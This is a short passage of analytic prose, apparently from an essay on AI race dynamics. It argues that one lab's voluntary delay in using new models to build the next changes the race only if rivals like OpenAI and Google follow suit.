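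Even the longer delay would mainly show that Anthropic behaves differently from other companies, and it might not change the outcome for everyone else. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped for a year, a rival that kept going would reach the same point after three months and then take the lead. The leader's identity would change the course of the race only if other companies copied its caution even when this set them back significantly. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators does not meet that standard, because it barely reduces OpenAI's lead. If Anthropic alone began waiting two months before using each new model to build the next one, and OpenAI and Google then decided to do the same, that would be much stronger evidence.
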